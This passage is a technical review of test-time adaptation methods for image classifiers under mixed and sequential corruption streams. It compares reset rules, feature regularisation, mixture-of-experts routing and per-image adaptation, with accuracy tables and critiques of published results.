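Low entropy is an unreliable sign of collapse. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested SAR on a group-normalized ResNet-50 with single images sorted by class. On elastic transformation, SAR's accuracy fell to 13.9%, below the source model's, but its reset rule never triggered. On a sequential stream, the rule triggered about 9,000 times per run, but each time it restored weights saved at the start of the current corruption, when the model was already damaged.

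An alternative to SAR's reset rule stores one image for each predicted class and regularly reclassifies them. If more than a quarter of the stored images receive the same label, it restores the source weights. With this detector in place of its own rule, SAR reset three times per run, and its accuracy on the sequential stream rose from 21.6% to 38.5%.

### Feature regularization in SAR2

The entropy threshold keeps out many harmful images but doesn't remove the model's initial bias. SAR2, the 2025 extension of SAR, adds two loss terms that act on the features.

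One term is the inequity $I$. Minimizing it pulls the prediction for the centroid back toward uncertainty, which counteracts a preference for any single class. The other is redundancy, which measures how strongly different features vary together. If $c_{ij}$ is the correlation between features $i$ and $j$, and there are $D$ features, then

$$R = \frac{1}{D-1}\sum_{i \neq j} c_{ij}^2$$

Redundancy is high when many features carry the same information, as they must in a model that represents all images alike. In the collapse on Gaussian noise, redundancy stayed level while Tent was still improving accuracy, then rose steeply. Redundancy depends on how the features vary around their average vector, so subtracting that vector doesn't change $R$. Inequity is a different measure because it depends on where the average vector lies.

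Computing these terms directly from a test batch would cause problems. In a batch with only one class, the centroid should favor that class, and lowering redundancy could push apart images that belong together. SAR2 therefore works with one average feature vector per class, which it keeps in a bank. For each batch it does the following:

1. It groups the images by predicted class and averages their features, which gives a centroid $c_i$ for each class $i$ in the batch.
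2. It takes the stored centroids $\tilde{c}_i$ for all other classes from the bank.
3. It computes $R$ and $I$ over this combined set and updates the affine parameters, provided that the set covers at least 100 classes.
4. It updates the bank by $\tilde{c}_i \leftarrow 0.1\,\tilde{c}_i + 0.9\,c_i$ for the classes in the batch.

The complete loss is

$$S(x)\,E^{SA}(x;\Theta) + \alpha R^{SA} + \beta I^{SA}$$

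where $S(x)$ is 1 for images below the entropy threshold and 0 for the others, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed weights, and the superscript SA again denotes the value after the worst small perturbation.

An older way to keep a model from favoring one class is to average its predictions over a batch and make that average as even as possible across classes. With 64 images and 1,000 classes, an even average leaves each class a total probability of 0.064, so the loss penalizes confident predictions even when they are all correct and all different. Inequity avoids this by averaging the features before they reach the classifier. Niu and colleagues compared the two methods as additions to Tent, adapting to one corruption at a time. Evening out the predictions raised the accuracy of the group-normalized ResNet-50 from 25.1% to 38.2%, and inequity raised it to 48.9%. The transformer's accuracy rose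 from 47.9% to 53.8% with even predictions and to 59.3% with inequity.

On the mixed stream, SAR2 raised the transformer's accuracy to 61.2%, from 57.1% with SAR. Adding only the redundancy term gave 60.3%, and adding only the inequity term gave 58.9%. Some of SAR2's advantage may come from its higher learning rate, which is five times SAR's on the transformer and four times SAR's on the ResNet, though the extra terms may be what makes these larger steps safe. SAR2 took 226 seconds for 50,000 images, about twice as long as SAR, because it computes its feature terms on all images.

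### EATA, DeYO, ReCAP and ROID

Other methods, including EATA, also control which images may change the model and by how much. Besides applying the entropy threshold, EATA skips an image if its prediction is too similar to a running average of recent predictions, so a class that is becoming dominant has less influence on the next updates. EATA also penalizes changes to the parameters that matter most on ordinary images, and it needs about 2,000 such images to identify those parameters.

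DeYO addresses confident predictions based on the wrong features, such as a background texture. It breaks up the shapes in a copy of the image and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. It uses the image in the update only if the probability falls by more than 0.2, which suggests that the model relied on the object's shape. ReCAP evaluates an image by the predictions in a region around its features, which favors images far from every class boundary. It also uses SAR's reset rule.

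ROID, by Marsden and colleagues, gives images weights instead of accepting or rejecting them. It keeps a running average $\bar{y}$ of its predictions, with a weight of 0.9 on the past, and gives a prediction $\hat{y}$ the diversity weight

$$w_{\text{div}} = 1 - \frac{\hat{y}^\top \bar{y}}{\|\hat{y}\|\,\|\bar{y}\|}$$

Suppose the recent average prediction over three classes is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). A new prediction of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) gets a weight of 0.005, and a prediction of (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) gets 0.82. Further predictions like the first therefore barely reinforce the favored class. In a biased model, this rule also gives high weights to predictions that are merely uncertain, so ROID combines it with a second weight that depends on entropy.

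ROID replaces the entropy with a related loss in which uncertain predictions contribute less to the gradient. Probabilities above 0.99 contribute nothing, which stops the scores from growing without limit. Its small step back toward the source model after each update, called weight ensembling, is an average of the current weights $\theta_t$ and the source weights $\theta_0$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = 0.99\,\theta_t + 0.01\,\theta_0$$

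This averaging limits how far the model can drift. If every update moved the weights by the same small step, their distance from the source model would level off at 99 steps. Without the averaging, it would reach 11,719 steps by the end of a full mixed stream. The averaging slightly raised ROID's error on mixed streams, so ROID's stability there probably depends more on how it weights images.

Niu and colleagues compared these methods on the full mixed stream, using batches of 64. They turned off ROID's correction for uneven class frequencies because it lowered accuracy in their tests.

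| Method | Group norm, severity 5 | Group norm, severity 3 | Transformer, severity 5 | Transformer, severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 30.6% | 54.0% | 29.9% | 53.8% |
| Tent | 13.4% | 33.1% | 16.5% | 70.2% |
| EATA | 38.1% | 56.1% | 55.7% | 69.6% |
| ROID | 36.9% | 56.9% | 52.9% | 68.2% |
| SAR | 38.3% | 57.4% | 57.1% | 70.7% |
| DeYO | 38.6% | 59.2% | 59.4% | 72.1% |
| ReCAP | 41.5% | 59.8% | 59.4% | 72.1% |
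| SAR2 | 43.3% | 59.8% | 61.2% | 72.9% |

Every method except Tent beats the source model in all four columns. Most of their advantage over Tent comes from avoiding collapse. On the transformer at severity 3, where Tent doesn't collapse, it beats EATA and ROID and trails SAR2 by only 2.7 points. The safeguards in EATA and ROID seem to reduce accuracy slightly when the model isn't at risk of collapse.

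The gain from adaptation also depends on the network. At severity 5, SAR2 gains 31.3 points on the transformer and 12.7 on the group-normalized ResNet-50, even though the two source models are less than a point apart.

### Correcting relations between channels

All these methods change the same parameters as Tent, one scale and one offset per channel. In *MixTTA*, Jung, Kim and Lee (2026) argue that this is too restrictive because corruptions also change the relations between channels. They compared the covariances of a transformer's features on clean images and on images with Gaussian noise. The difference grew with the severity of the noise and was largest in the early layers.

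Suppose that a corruption adds half of channel 1 to channel 2. No scale or offset for channel 2 can undo this, because the error depends on the value in channel 1. Subtracting half of channel 1 from channel 2 removes it exactly. MixTTA allows such corrections by adding a term to the layer's output:

$$y = \gamma \odot x + \beta + (AB)^\top x$$

Here $x$ denotes the normalized activations, and $\odot$ multiplies each channel by its own scale. A full matrix for a layer with 768 channels would have 589,824 entries. MixTTA builds the matrix from two smaller ones, $A$ with four columns and $B$ with four rows, which together have 6,144 entries. $B$ starts at zero, so the network initially behaves like the source model. When Jung and colleagues adapted a full matrix instead, accuracy fell to 0.1%.

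MixTTA takes two further steps to constrain the new term. Before each forward pass, it adjusts $B$ so that the diagonal of $AB$ is zero, which leaves the scaling of individual channels to $\gamma$. It also reduces by 90% the gradient component along the dominant direction of the four-dimensional space. Without this step, one direction can reinforce itself until it dominates the others, because the updates of $A$ and $B$ depend on each other.

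MixTTA is an add-on to other methods. Jung and colleagues tested it, again at severity 5, on a transformer that had 31.6% accuracy without adaptation.

| Method | One corruption at a time | Mixed stream | One corruption at a time, with MixTTA | Mixed stream, with MixTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 51.2% | 16.2% | 55.2% | 26.9% |
| EATA | 61.7% | 56.3% | 63.5% | 61.1% |
| SAR | 56.7% | 57.7% | 57.2% | 58.9% |
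| DeYO | 63.8% | 59.7% | 65.6% | 62.5% |
| ReCAP | 64.0% | 60.1% | 64.9% | 62.4% |

MixTTA helps all five methods more on the mixed stream than on single corruptions. DeYO, for example, gains 2.8 points on the mixed stream and 1.8 on single corruptions. MixTTA doesn't prevent collapse by itself, since Tent with MixTTA remains 4.7 points below the unadapted model. It also applies the same correction to every image, so foggy and noisy images still share one matrix.

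SAR is slightly more accurate on the mixed stream than on single corruptions, with or without MixTTA, so mixing doesn't always make adaptation harder.

### Mixing or the length of the stream

Tent is less accurate on the mixed stream than on single corruptions, but mixing may not be the only cause, because the mixed stream is also 15 times as long and has no resets. Niu and colleagues describe this failure as instability over a long run.

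Entropy minimization can collapse even on a short stream with a single corruption. When the model was reset before each corruption, Tent left the transformer with 1.4% accuracy on shot noise, 19.7% on snow and 18.1% on frost. It left the group-normalized ResNet-50 less accurate than before adaptation on 10 of the 15 types. Chance also affects whether a run collapses. Hwang and colleagues adapted this network to fog alone with 100 random seeds and counted a run as collapsed if its accuracy fell below 5%. Tent collapsed in every run, DeYO in 66 and ReCAP in 33, while EATA and SAR never did.

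A long stream without mixing can also cause collapse. Hwang and colleagues ran each method through the 15 corruptions in sequence, with shuffled labels and 50,000 images per corruption, so the stream was as long as a full mixed stream. They compared this with resetting the model before each corruption. All methods updated after each image.

| Method | Group norm, with resets | Group norm, no resets | Transformer, with resets | Transformer, no resets |
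|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 24.1% | 1.3% | 51.0% | 47.9% |
| EATA | 38.2% | 27.3% | 62.2% | 59.9% |
| SAR | 35.9% | 12.7% | 57.8% | 59.2% |
| DeYO | 42.9% | 12.5% | 62.9% | 60.7% |
| ReCAP | 46.9% | 13.9% | 65.0% | 61.4% |

Leaving out the resets made four of the five methods collapse on the group-normalized network. DeYO had 47.9% accuracy on impulse noise, the third corruption, but dropped to 10.8% on defocus blur and to about 0.2% by the end. SAR, DeYO and ReCAP all stayed above 38% on the mixed stream of Niu and colleagues, which had the same length. The batch sizes differ, so the comparison is rough, but the mixture seems to have protected these methods. A mixed batch nearly always contains some brightened or JPEG-compressed images, which the model still classifies fairly well, whereas a sequential stream can contain tens of thousands of blurred images in a row with no easier ones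 among them.

With the transformer, by contrast, Tent lost only 3.1 points on the long sequential stream but about 30 points or more on the mixed one. This is only weak evidence that mixing causes the transformer's collapse, because the sequential result isn't reliable across settings. Niu and colleagues also ran Tent on a sequential stream with a transformer, using batches of 64 and images sorted by class, and its accuracy was 2.3%. Hwang and colleagues tested sorted images too, but one at a time, and measured 48.9%. Batch size and learning rate may therefore matter as much as the order of the corruptions.

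In tests by Hwang and colleagues, most of the accuracy EATA lost on the sequential stream came from running too long without a reset. With a group-normalized network and images sorted by class, EATA had 7.6% accuracy without resets and 30.8% when the model restarted at every corruption. RDumb, which returned EATA to its source weights every 64,000 images, reached 28.6% without knowing where the corruptions changed.

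Judging by its scores, Tent seems to have collapsed late on the mixed stream. The transformer's 16.5% accuracy on 750,000 images amounts to 123,750 correct predictions. Even at SAR2's 61.2% accuracy, a model would need about 202,000 images to make that many, so the transformer must have kept recognizing images well beyond the 50,000 of a single-corruption run. The same calculation for the group-normalized network, with SAR2's 43.3% as the maximum accuracy, gives 232,000 images. On Gaussian noise alone, that network began to collapse after fewer than 8,000. Accuracy on the mixed stream may have begun to decline early, but a complete collapse within the first 50,000 images would have left far fewer correct predictions.

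There is also evidence that mixing domains makes the collapse worse. Marsden and colleagues tracked how far the distribution of Tent's predicted classes drifted from the true one. On ImageNet-C, lengthening the stream was enough to drive Tent to a trivial solution, and the drift was much faster when the domains changed more often. They lengthened the single-domain runs by repeating the same images, which kept the corruption constant. But their networks used batch normalization, so mixed statistics could have caused part of the faster drift.

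Separating the two explanations requires four kinds of run on a network with group or layer normalization, all with the same batch size and learning rate. Niu and colleagues report two of the four results for Tent on the transformer at severity 5.

| | Reset after 50,000 images | No reset for 750,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| One corruption | 47.9% | one domain repeated 15 times |
| All 15 corruptions mixed | mixed stream with 14 evenly spaced resets | 16.5% |

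The mixed stream with resets is the more important of the missing runs. It would use the same 750,000 images as the 15 separate runs, restart from the source model as often, and make the same number of updates after each start. Only the composition of the batches would differ, so the gap between its accuracy and the separate runs' 47.9% would measure the effect of mixing. The gap between its accuracy and the mixed stream's 16.5% without resets would measure the effect of adapting continuously.

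The repeated single-domain runs would show whether a long stream does the same damage without a mixture of domains. Each photograph would appear 15 times, as in the mixed stream, but the experimenter should reapply the corruption each time so that the model doesn't see identical images.

At the speed Niu and colleagues measured for Tent with the group-normalized ResNet-50, the mixed stream with resets would take only about half an hour on one V100 graphics card, and the repeated runs for all 15 domains would take about seven hours. Severity 3 would be the most informative setting for the ResNet. In tests there with one image per batch, Tent reached 55.2% on separate corruptions, slightly above the source model's 54.0%, but only 33.1% on the mixed stream. If resets brought the mixed result back to about 55%, an operator could prevent the collapse by resetting the model on a schedule. If it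 stayed near 33%, the corruptions would be interfering with one another within each update, and no reset schedule would fix that.

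## Separate parameters for conflicting updates

If corruptions interfere with one another within a single update, one remedy is to give them separate parameters. A network could then learn one correction for fog and another for noise, and apply whichever suits the image. This helps only if the corrections differ and the method can identify which one an image needs.

### How far the updates for 15 corruptions agree

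To measure how much the corrections differ, Fan and colleagues used Tent to adapt a separate copy of the source model to each of the 15 ImageNet-C domains. They then compared the total parameter changes by cosine similarity. The average similarity was 0.69, but the similarity between fog and some other domains was close to zero. They conclude that the directions are misaligned and that one shared update can't work well for all the corruptions.

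But an average cosine of 0.69 is weak evidence of conflict. A small gradient descent step on corruption A changes the loss on corruption B by about $-\alpha\, g_A^\top g_B$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients of the two losses. The product $g_A^\top g_B$ has the same sign as the cosine, so the step lowers B's loss if the cosine is positive and raises it only if the cosine is negative. If the total changes behave like gradients, an average of 0.69 means that most updates for one corruption also lower the entropy on others. Similarly, a value near zero for fog would mean that the other updates have little effect on its entropy.

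The shared part is also large. If all 15 changes had the same length and every pair had a cosine of 0.69, each change would have a cosine of 0.84 with their average, and the average direction would account for 71% of each change's squared length. Fog lowers the average cosine between pairs. If its cosine with all 14 other domains were zero, the remaining 91 pairs would average 0.80.

Fan and colleagues also argue that misalignment is inevitable, because the expected cosine between two parameter changes tends to 0.5 in a model with many parameters. They treat the source parameters and two sets of adapted parameters as three independent draws from the same normal distribution. Each change is then an adapted set minus the same source parameters, and this shared term alone produces a correlation of one half. But real adaptation starts at the source parameters and moves a short way from them.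 If each change were an independent random step from that point, the expected cosine would be zero, so 0.69 is far above what unrelated updates would give.

The measurement may overstate or understate how much the useful corrections have in common. Some of the shared change may only make predictions more confident on any image, which lowers entropy without correcting anything. The low values for fog could come from a collapsed run, whose direction may not resemble any useful correction. Tent always collapsed on fog in the tests by Hwang and colleagues, although they used a different network.

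Accuracy is a more direct test of whether updates conflict. Marsden and colleagues' ResNet-50 became less accurate on the contrast corruption after adapting to Gaussian noise, so those updates did conflict, but that network used batch normalization. Li Combeau and colleagues adapted a layer-normalized transformer to one new ImageNet-C corruption at a time, then tested it on all the corruptions so far. Without stored images, its average score rose from 50.7% to 52.6%, so any loss on the older corruptions seems to have been smaller than the gain on the new one.

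### How MoETTA chooses parameters for an image

MoETTA, by Fan and colleagues, adapts a mixture of experts, a network in which a router sends each input to one or a few of several sets of weights, called experts. Experts are usually large blocks of a network, but in MoETTA each is only a scale and an offset for a layer normalization layer. Every such layer except the first has its own router and experts, with nine experts per layer on the classical mixture and eleven on potpourri and potpourri+.

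A layer processes an image as follows:

1. It averages the image's token vectors, which gives one vector $\bar z$ with an entry per channel.
2. The router, a single linear map $W$, turns this vector into one probability per expert, $p = \text{softmax}(W\bar z)$.
3. The layer selects the expert $e$ with the highest probability.
4. It normalizes each token as usual to get $\hat x$, then adds the expert's parameters to the frozen pretrained ones:

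$$y = (\gamma + \gamma_e) \odot \hat x + (\beta + \beta_e)$$

The experts start at zero, so at first the network gives the same predictions as the source model whichever experts the routers select. Adaptation changes only the experts and the routers. Because the routers select experts separately in each layer, two foggy images can share an expert in one layer and use different ones in the next.

Choosing the highest probability creates a problem for learning. A small change in the probabilities usually leaves the choice unchanged, so the entropy loss gives the router no gradient. MoETTA therefore multiplies the expert's parameters by

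$$c = \frac{p_e}{\text{const}(p_e)}$$

where the denominator has the same value as $p_e$ but counts as a constant in the backward pass. The factor equals 1, so predictions don't change, but its derivative with respect to $p_e$ is $1/p_e$. The derivative of the entropy $H$ with respect to $p_e$ then becomes

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial p_e} = \frac{1}{p_e}\left(\gamma_e^\top \frac{\partial H}{\partial \gamma_e} + \beta_e^\top \frac{\partial H}{\partial \beta_e}\right)$$

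If enlarging the expert's correction would lower the image's entropy, this derivative is negative and the update raises the expert's probability for similar images. On the first batch, the derivative is zero because the experts are zero, so only the balancing loss updates the router.

This process does not use any information about corruption types. Fan and colleagues show that the experts within a layer diverge during adaptation, most in the early layers. Specialization by corruption would cause this divergence, but a router that sorted images by subject could also cause it.

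### The balancing loss and the entropy filter

A router that sends every image to the same expert turns MoETTA back into a method with one shared set of parameters. To prevent this, each layer has a balancing loss. For $N$ experts, let $F_i$ be the share of the batch that goes to expert $i$ and $P_i$ the average probability that the router gives this expert over the whole batch. The loss is

$$L_{\text{bal}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i P_i$$

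If nine experts are used equally, every $F_i$ is 1/9 and the loss is $9 \times \frac{1}{9} \times \sum_i P_i = 1$, because the probabilities sum to 1. If one expert receives every image with probability 1, the loss is $9 \times 1 \times 1 = 9$.

Fan and colleagues state that the loss can never be less than 1, but their proof contains an error. They correctly note that each image's highest probability is at least $1/N$, so the average of these over the batch is too. They then incorrectly equate this average with $\sum_i F_i P_i$. The average counts an expert's probability only on the images that go to that expert, whereas $P_i$ averages it over all images.

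A batch of three images and two experts shows that the bound itself is false. Suppose that the router gives two images probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the third image 0 and 1. Then $F$ is (2/3, 1/3), $P$ is (0.34, 0.66), and the loss is $2 \times (0.227 + 0.220) = 0.89$. The loss equals 1 whenever the experts receive equal shares, however confident the router is, so the proof is also wrong that this happens only when every image has uniform probabilities. This suits the method, which is meant to make clear choices.

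The loss can even be close to 1 when routing has failed. If the router gives one expert a probability of 0.12 and the other eight 0.11 for every image, the first expert receives the entire batch, yet the loss is $9 \times 0.12 = 1.08$. The gradient keeps the experts in use. The derivative with respect to $P_i$ is $N F_i$, so the update most strongly lowers the probability of the expert that receives the most images, and in this example a small change is enough to redirect images. The error in the proof therefore does not affect the measured accuracies.

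MoETTA also filters images by entropy, as SAR does, but with a moving threshold. The paper defines the threshold step by step, multiplying the previous value by the ratio of the new average entropy to the old one. These ratios cancel, so the threshold is simply the average entropy of all images so far. Among the images below it, MoETTA gives more weight to confident predictions, and one with an entropy lower by 1 counts 2.7 times as much. If $S$ is the set of accepted images, the complete loss is

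$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} e^{E_0 - H(x)}\,H(x) + \lambda \bar H \sum_{\text{layers}} L_{\text{bal}}$$

Here $E_0$ is a constant, $\bar H$ is the running average entropy, and $\lambda$ is 0.2 on the classical mixture and 0.5 on the other two. On potpourri+, 76% of the images passed the filter.

### Accuracy on the three mixtures

The table gives averages over three runs at severity 5 with batches of 64. MGTTA uses a small network, trained beforehand on extra clean and shifted images, to turn gradients into updates. Fan and colleagues did not run MGTTA on ConvNeXt-B because its normalization layers differ in size, which makes the small network harder to train.

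| Network and mixture | Source model | Tent | EATA | MGTTA | MoETTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, classical | 55.5% | 63.2% | 64.3% | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| ViT-B/16, potpourri | 54.2% | 61.0% | 62.0% | 63.0% | 65.1% |
| ViT-B/16, potpourri+ | 55.9% | 62.3% | 63.2% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B, classical | 54.8% | 58.9% | 64.5% | not run | 67.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B, potpourri | 53.9% | 58.2% | 62.7% | not run | 65.7% |
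| ConvNeXt-B, potpourri+ | 55.7% | 59.7% | 63.9% | not run | 66.7% |

MoETTA has the highest accuracy in every row. It leads MGTTA by 1.0 to 2.1 points, and it leads EATA by about 3 points on both networks. These differences are much larger than the variation between runs, which is at most 0.08 points for MoETTA. The lead over MGTTA is greater on potpourri and potpourri+, as one would expect if separate parameters help more with more varied images, but the lead over EATA hardly changes.

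The larger ViT-L/16, with 304 million parameters, gained 7.8 points on the classical mixture to reach 68.8%, and 6.8 points on potpourri+ to reach 68.0%. EATA collapsed to 1.4% on potpourri+ with this network.

The method took 2.47 times as long as the unadapted model, compared with 2.26 for Tent, 2.39 for EATA, 3.17 for DeYO and 4.40 for SAR. Each image passes through the network once and uses one expert per layer, so having more experts adds little computation.

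### What happens without the experts

Fan and colleagues removed parts of MoETTA one at a time from ViT-B/16.

| Version | Classical | Potpourri | Potpourri+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 67.3% | 65.1% | 66.2% |
| No entropy filter | 67.0% | 64.0% | 57.6% |
| No extra weight for confident images | 62.9% | 60.5% | 61.8% |
| No entropy gradient to the routers | 65.2% | 62.8% | 63.9% |
| No balancing loss | 26.3% | 16.3% | 21.3% |
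| One expert for the whole batch | 28.7% | 28.6% | 25.0% |
| Same expert number in every layer | 17.4% | 27.1% | 15.2% |
| No experts | 22.4% | 17.9% | 26.9% |

Removing the experts lowers accuracy on the classical mixture by 44.9 points. This drop does not show that separate parameters are essential, because Tent reached 63.2% on the same stream with the same network and no experts.

The learning rate probably explains most of the discrepancy. Fan and colleagues tuned the rate for each competing method, and Tent's accuracy fell from 63.1% at 0.0005 to 53.6% at 0.001. DeYO's fell from 63.9% at 0.00005 to 34.1% at 0.0005. MoETTA uses 0.001, and the version without experts presumably kept that rate.

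A learning rate that is safe for MoETTA's nine experts can be far too high for a single shared set of parameters. MoETTA averages the loss over all the accepted images in a batch, but each expert receives gradients only from its own images, about seven of 64 if the images are split equally. Removing the experts without changing the learning rate therefore makes the updates up to nine times as large, and the extra weight on confident images enlarges them further.

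The same problem affects two other versions. Without the balancing loss, a router can send all images to one expert. When the router chooses one expert per batch, that expert receives the full update. The version that uses the same expert number in every layer is harder to explain, because it can still divide the images nine ways. Its router may have ended up choosing the same expert for every image, or choosing separately in each layer may itself matter.

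EATA is a better baseline for measuring what the experts contribute. Like MoETTA, it filters and weights images by entropy, but it has one set of parameters and a tuned learning rate. MoETTA beats it by 2.9 points on the classical mixture. When the routers receive no entropy gradient, MoETTA's accuracy falls to 65.2%, so learning which expert suits an image accounts for about two of those points. Testing a version with randomly assigned experts would show how much of the rest comes from smaller steps.

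Another result fits poorly with the idea that experts specialize in corruptions. Fan and colleagues suggest that experts differ most in the early layers because these layers handle the textures that corruptions change. But freezing the first few normalization layers gave higher accuracy than giving them experts, so the differences in the early layers were not what made the method work.

### Grouping images by fine detail

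A method can also divide the images before they reach the network. Su, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Un-mixing Test-time Adaptation under Heterogeneous Data Streams*, do this with FreDA, which groups images by their high frequencies, the part of an image that contains fine detail. Noise adds fine detail and blur removes it, so these frequencies can reveal the corruption even when the subjects differ. For each batch, FreDA does the following:

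1. It applies a Fourier transform to each image, which gives the strength of every frequency, and discards the lowest ones.
2. It divides the latest 512 images into four groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest group average.
3. Each group has its own copy of the model. The copy updates on the group's most recent images, enough to fill a batch, after a filter like EATA's. Besides minimizing entropy, it learns to give the same prediction when the strengths of an image's frequencies change slightly at random.
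4. The updated copies classify the images of their own groups.
5. Every ten batches, FreDA averages the copies, weighted by group size, and all four continue from the average.

Unlike Tent, FreDA classifies each batch after the update, which may give it a small advantage.

Grouping improves batch statistics. Su and colleagues replaced only the normalization statistics on mixed streams. Computing them within each group instead of over the whole batch raised accuracy from 66.2% to 71.5% on CIFAR-10-C and from 17.5% to 22.4% on ImageNet-C.

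The full FreDA method reached 77.1% accuracy on mixed CIFAR-10-C, 65.3% on CIFAR-100-C and 32.8% on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50. The best competitor on ImageNet-C was ETA (EATA without its penalty on parameter changes), at 27.1%. FreDA's lead over ETA averaged 17.5 points on the three kinds of noise but only 2.7 points on the other 12 corruptions. One would expect this if the grouping works, because noise stands out most in the high frequencies. Four groups were enough, since eight gave almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-C and 16 lowered it by 3.3 points.

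The separate weights matter much less than the separate statistics. Su and colleagues varied how often FreDA averages its four copies. Averaging after every batch keeps the copies within one update of each other, yet accuracy on ImageNet-C changed by only 0.1 points with the ResNet-50 and rose by 0.4 points with a vision transformer. With an interval of 1,000 batches, which is longer than the whole CIFAR stream, the copies never merged, and accuracy rose by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10-C but fell by 8.5 on CIFAR-100-C. Copies that stay apart each learn from fewer images, which probably hurts more when there are 100 classes.

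Su and colleagues also ran the same methods on sequential ImageNet-C streams. Converted from error rates, the accuracies are as follows.

| Method | ResNet-50, sequential | ResNet-50, mixed | Transformer, sequential | Transformer, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 18.0% | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| Tent | 37.4% | 13.6% | 45.5% | 45.0% |
| SAR | 38.1% | 20.6% | 48.3% | 47.7% |
| ETA | 39.8% | 27.1% | 50.2% | 48.3% |
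| FreDA | 39.8% | 32.8% | 52.1% | 51.2% |

With the ResNet-50, FreDA ties with ETA on the sequential stream and leads by 5.7 points on the mixed one, so its advantage comes entirely from handling the mixture better. With the transformer, each method loses less than two points when the stream is mixed, and FreDA already leads ETA by 1.9 points on the sequential stream. Most of its 2.9-point lead on the mixed stream must therefore come from something other than handling the mixture, such as the extra loss term or the repeated use of recent images.

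These results are the best evidence here that updates for different corruptions conflict little in a layer-normalized transformer, at least while the model stays stable. Tent did not collapse in this test, but with other pretrained weights it fell to 16.5% on the mixed stream of Niu and colleagues.

FreDA also improved results on a mixture without synthetic corruptions. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from five hospitals. A model trained on images from one hospital and adapted with FreDA to a mixture of the others reached 72.1% accuracy, 5.9 points higher than the next best method.

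### Style clusters and low-rank experts

Other methods assign images by style, defined by statistics of the network's early activations, similar to those DOSE records. *Test-time Adaptation in the Dynamic World with Compound Domain Knowledge Management* (2022) takes these statistics from the first layers of a ResNet and compares them with a stored prototype for each of several modules. The module with the closest prototype processes the image and adapts to it. K-means clustering of the source images produces the initial prototypes before deployment, and a faster matching rule replaces clustering afterwards.

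*ReservoirTTA* (Vray, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to whole adapted models. It clusters style features as images arrive, adds a model when it detects a new domain, and sends each image to the model for its cluster. It works on top of existing adaptation methods.

Vray and colleagues designed ReservoirTTA for long streams in which domains evolve or return, and they test it on three such streams. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) includes results for 20 passes through the ImageNet-C corruptions in sequence. With ReservoirTTA added, one method's accuracy rose from 31.5% on the first pass to 36.6% on the second and was 37.1% on the last. RoTTA, which adapts a single model, peaked at 21.9% on the seventh pass and ended at 13.0%.

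That shows that remembering a domain until it returns is useful. A fully mixed stream is different because the clusters have to form while all 15 corruptions arrive together. The roadside server falls between these cases because its requests are mixed, but each camera's weather lasts for hours.

BECoTTA, a 2024 method for sequential streams, uses low-rank experts. Each expert is a correction made from two narrow matrices, like the one in MixTTA, and a router blends the experts according to the input. Fan and colleagues tested BECoTTA on their mixtures with six experts in every transformer block. They limited each expert to rank 1, the smallest possible, because higher ranks made the model collapse.

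On ViT-B/16, BECoTTA reached 61.6% on the classical mixture, below Tent's 63.2%, and about 59% on the other two mixtures. On ConvNeXt-B it was less accurate than the source model on all three, with 50.2%, 28.3% and 48.9%. It is also very sensitive to the learning rate, so routing alone evidently doesn't make adaptation stable. Its ViT-B/16 accuracy on the classical mixture fell from 61.6% at a learning rate of 0.00001 to 46.2% at twice that rate and 11.2% at ten times. The best rate was the lowest that Fan and colleagues tried, so a lower one might have done better.

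### Several models without routing

If experts help because their parameters are matched to corruptions, several models that all see the same images should gain little. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested such a design with three sets of normalization parameters. Every image passes through all three, and the method combines their outputs into the final prediction without assigning images to particular sets.

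They keep several sets of parameters because low entropy doesn't determine a single good model. They ran DeYO five times on zoom blur, one image at a time, changing only the random seed. The final entropy was always between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%.

The best version adds a term to keep the three sets from becoming alike. The term is meant to make the products $g_i^\top g_j$ small, where $g_i$ is the gradient of set $i$'s loss with respect to the input images. The printed formula has a minus sign, which would favor large products, so a plus sign was presumably intended.

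The table gives accuracies on the classical mixture at severity 5.

| Method | ResNet-50, group norm | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 30.6% | 29.9% |
| Tent | 29.8% | 32.4% |
| DeYO | 31.4% | 57.1% |
| SAR | 38.1% | 57.8% |
| Three sets, no added term | 33.1% | 60.6% |
| Three sets, gradient term | 34.4% | 61.4% |

Shamsi and colleagues report gains over the best earlier method of 3.0 points on the ResNet-50 and 4.3 points on the transformer, but the method they compare against is DeYO. Compared with SAR, their method is 3.6 points better on the transformer and 3.7 points worse on the ResNet-50. Using three sets of parameters alone accounts for 3.5 of the 4.3 points gained over DeYO on the transformer.

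A gain of that size without routing weakens the case that MoETTA's experts have to specialize in corruptions, because combining several models reduces the effect of any one model's errors, whatever images each has seen. The two results come from different pretrained weights and competing methods, so they don't show which approach is more accurate. The approaches do clearly differ in computation, since three sets take about three times as much as one, while MoETTA takes 9% longer than Tent.

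## Adapting anew for each image

When experts persist across images, a harmful update to one affects every later image that uses it. A method can prevent this by returning to the source model before each image. The model then can't drift or collapse over a long stream, but it also loses whatever it learned from earlier updates. The method has to base each adaptation on the image itself or on stored information about earlier images.

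### Agreement across altered copies

Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, adapt to one image at a time. Since minimizing the entropy of a single prediction mostly reinforces the favored class, MEMO makes $B$ copies of the image, each with random alterations, and lowers the entropy of their average prediction:

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} p(\tilde x_b), \qquad L = H(\bar p)$$

Here $\tilde x_b$ is the $b$-th copy. The loss is low only if the network's predictions for the copies are confident and agree. If the network is certain that one copy shows a dog and that another shows a cat, each prediction has an entropy of 0, but their average, half dog and half cat, has an entropy of 0.693. After one gradient step on all the weights, the network classifies the original image and then returns to its source weights.

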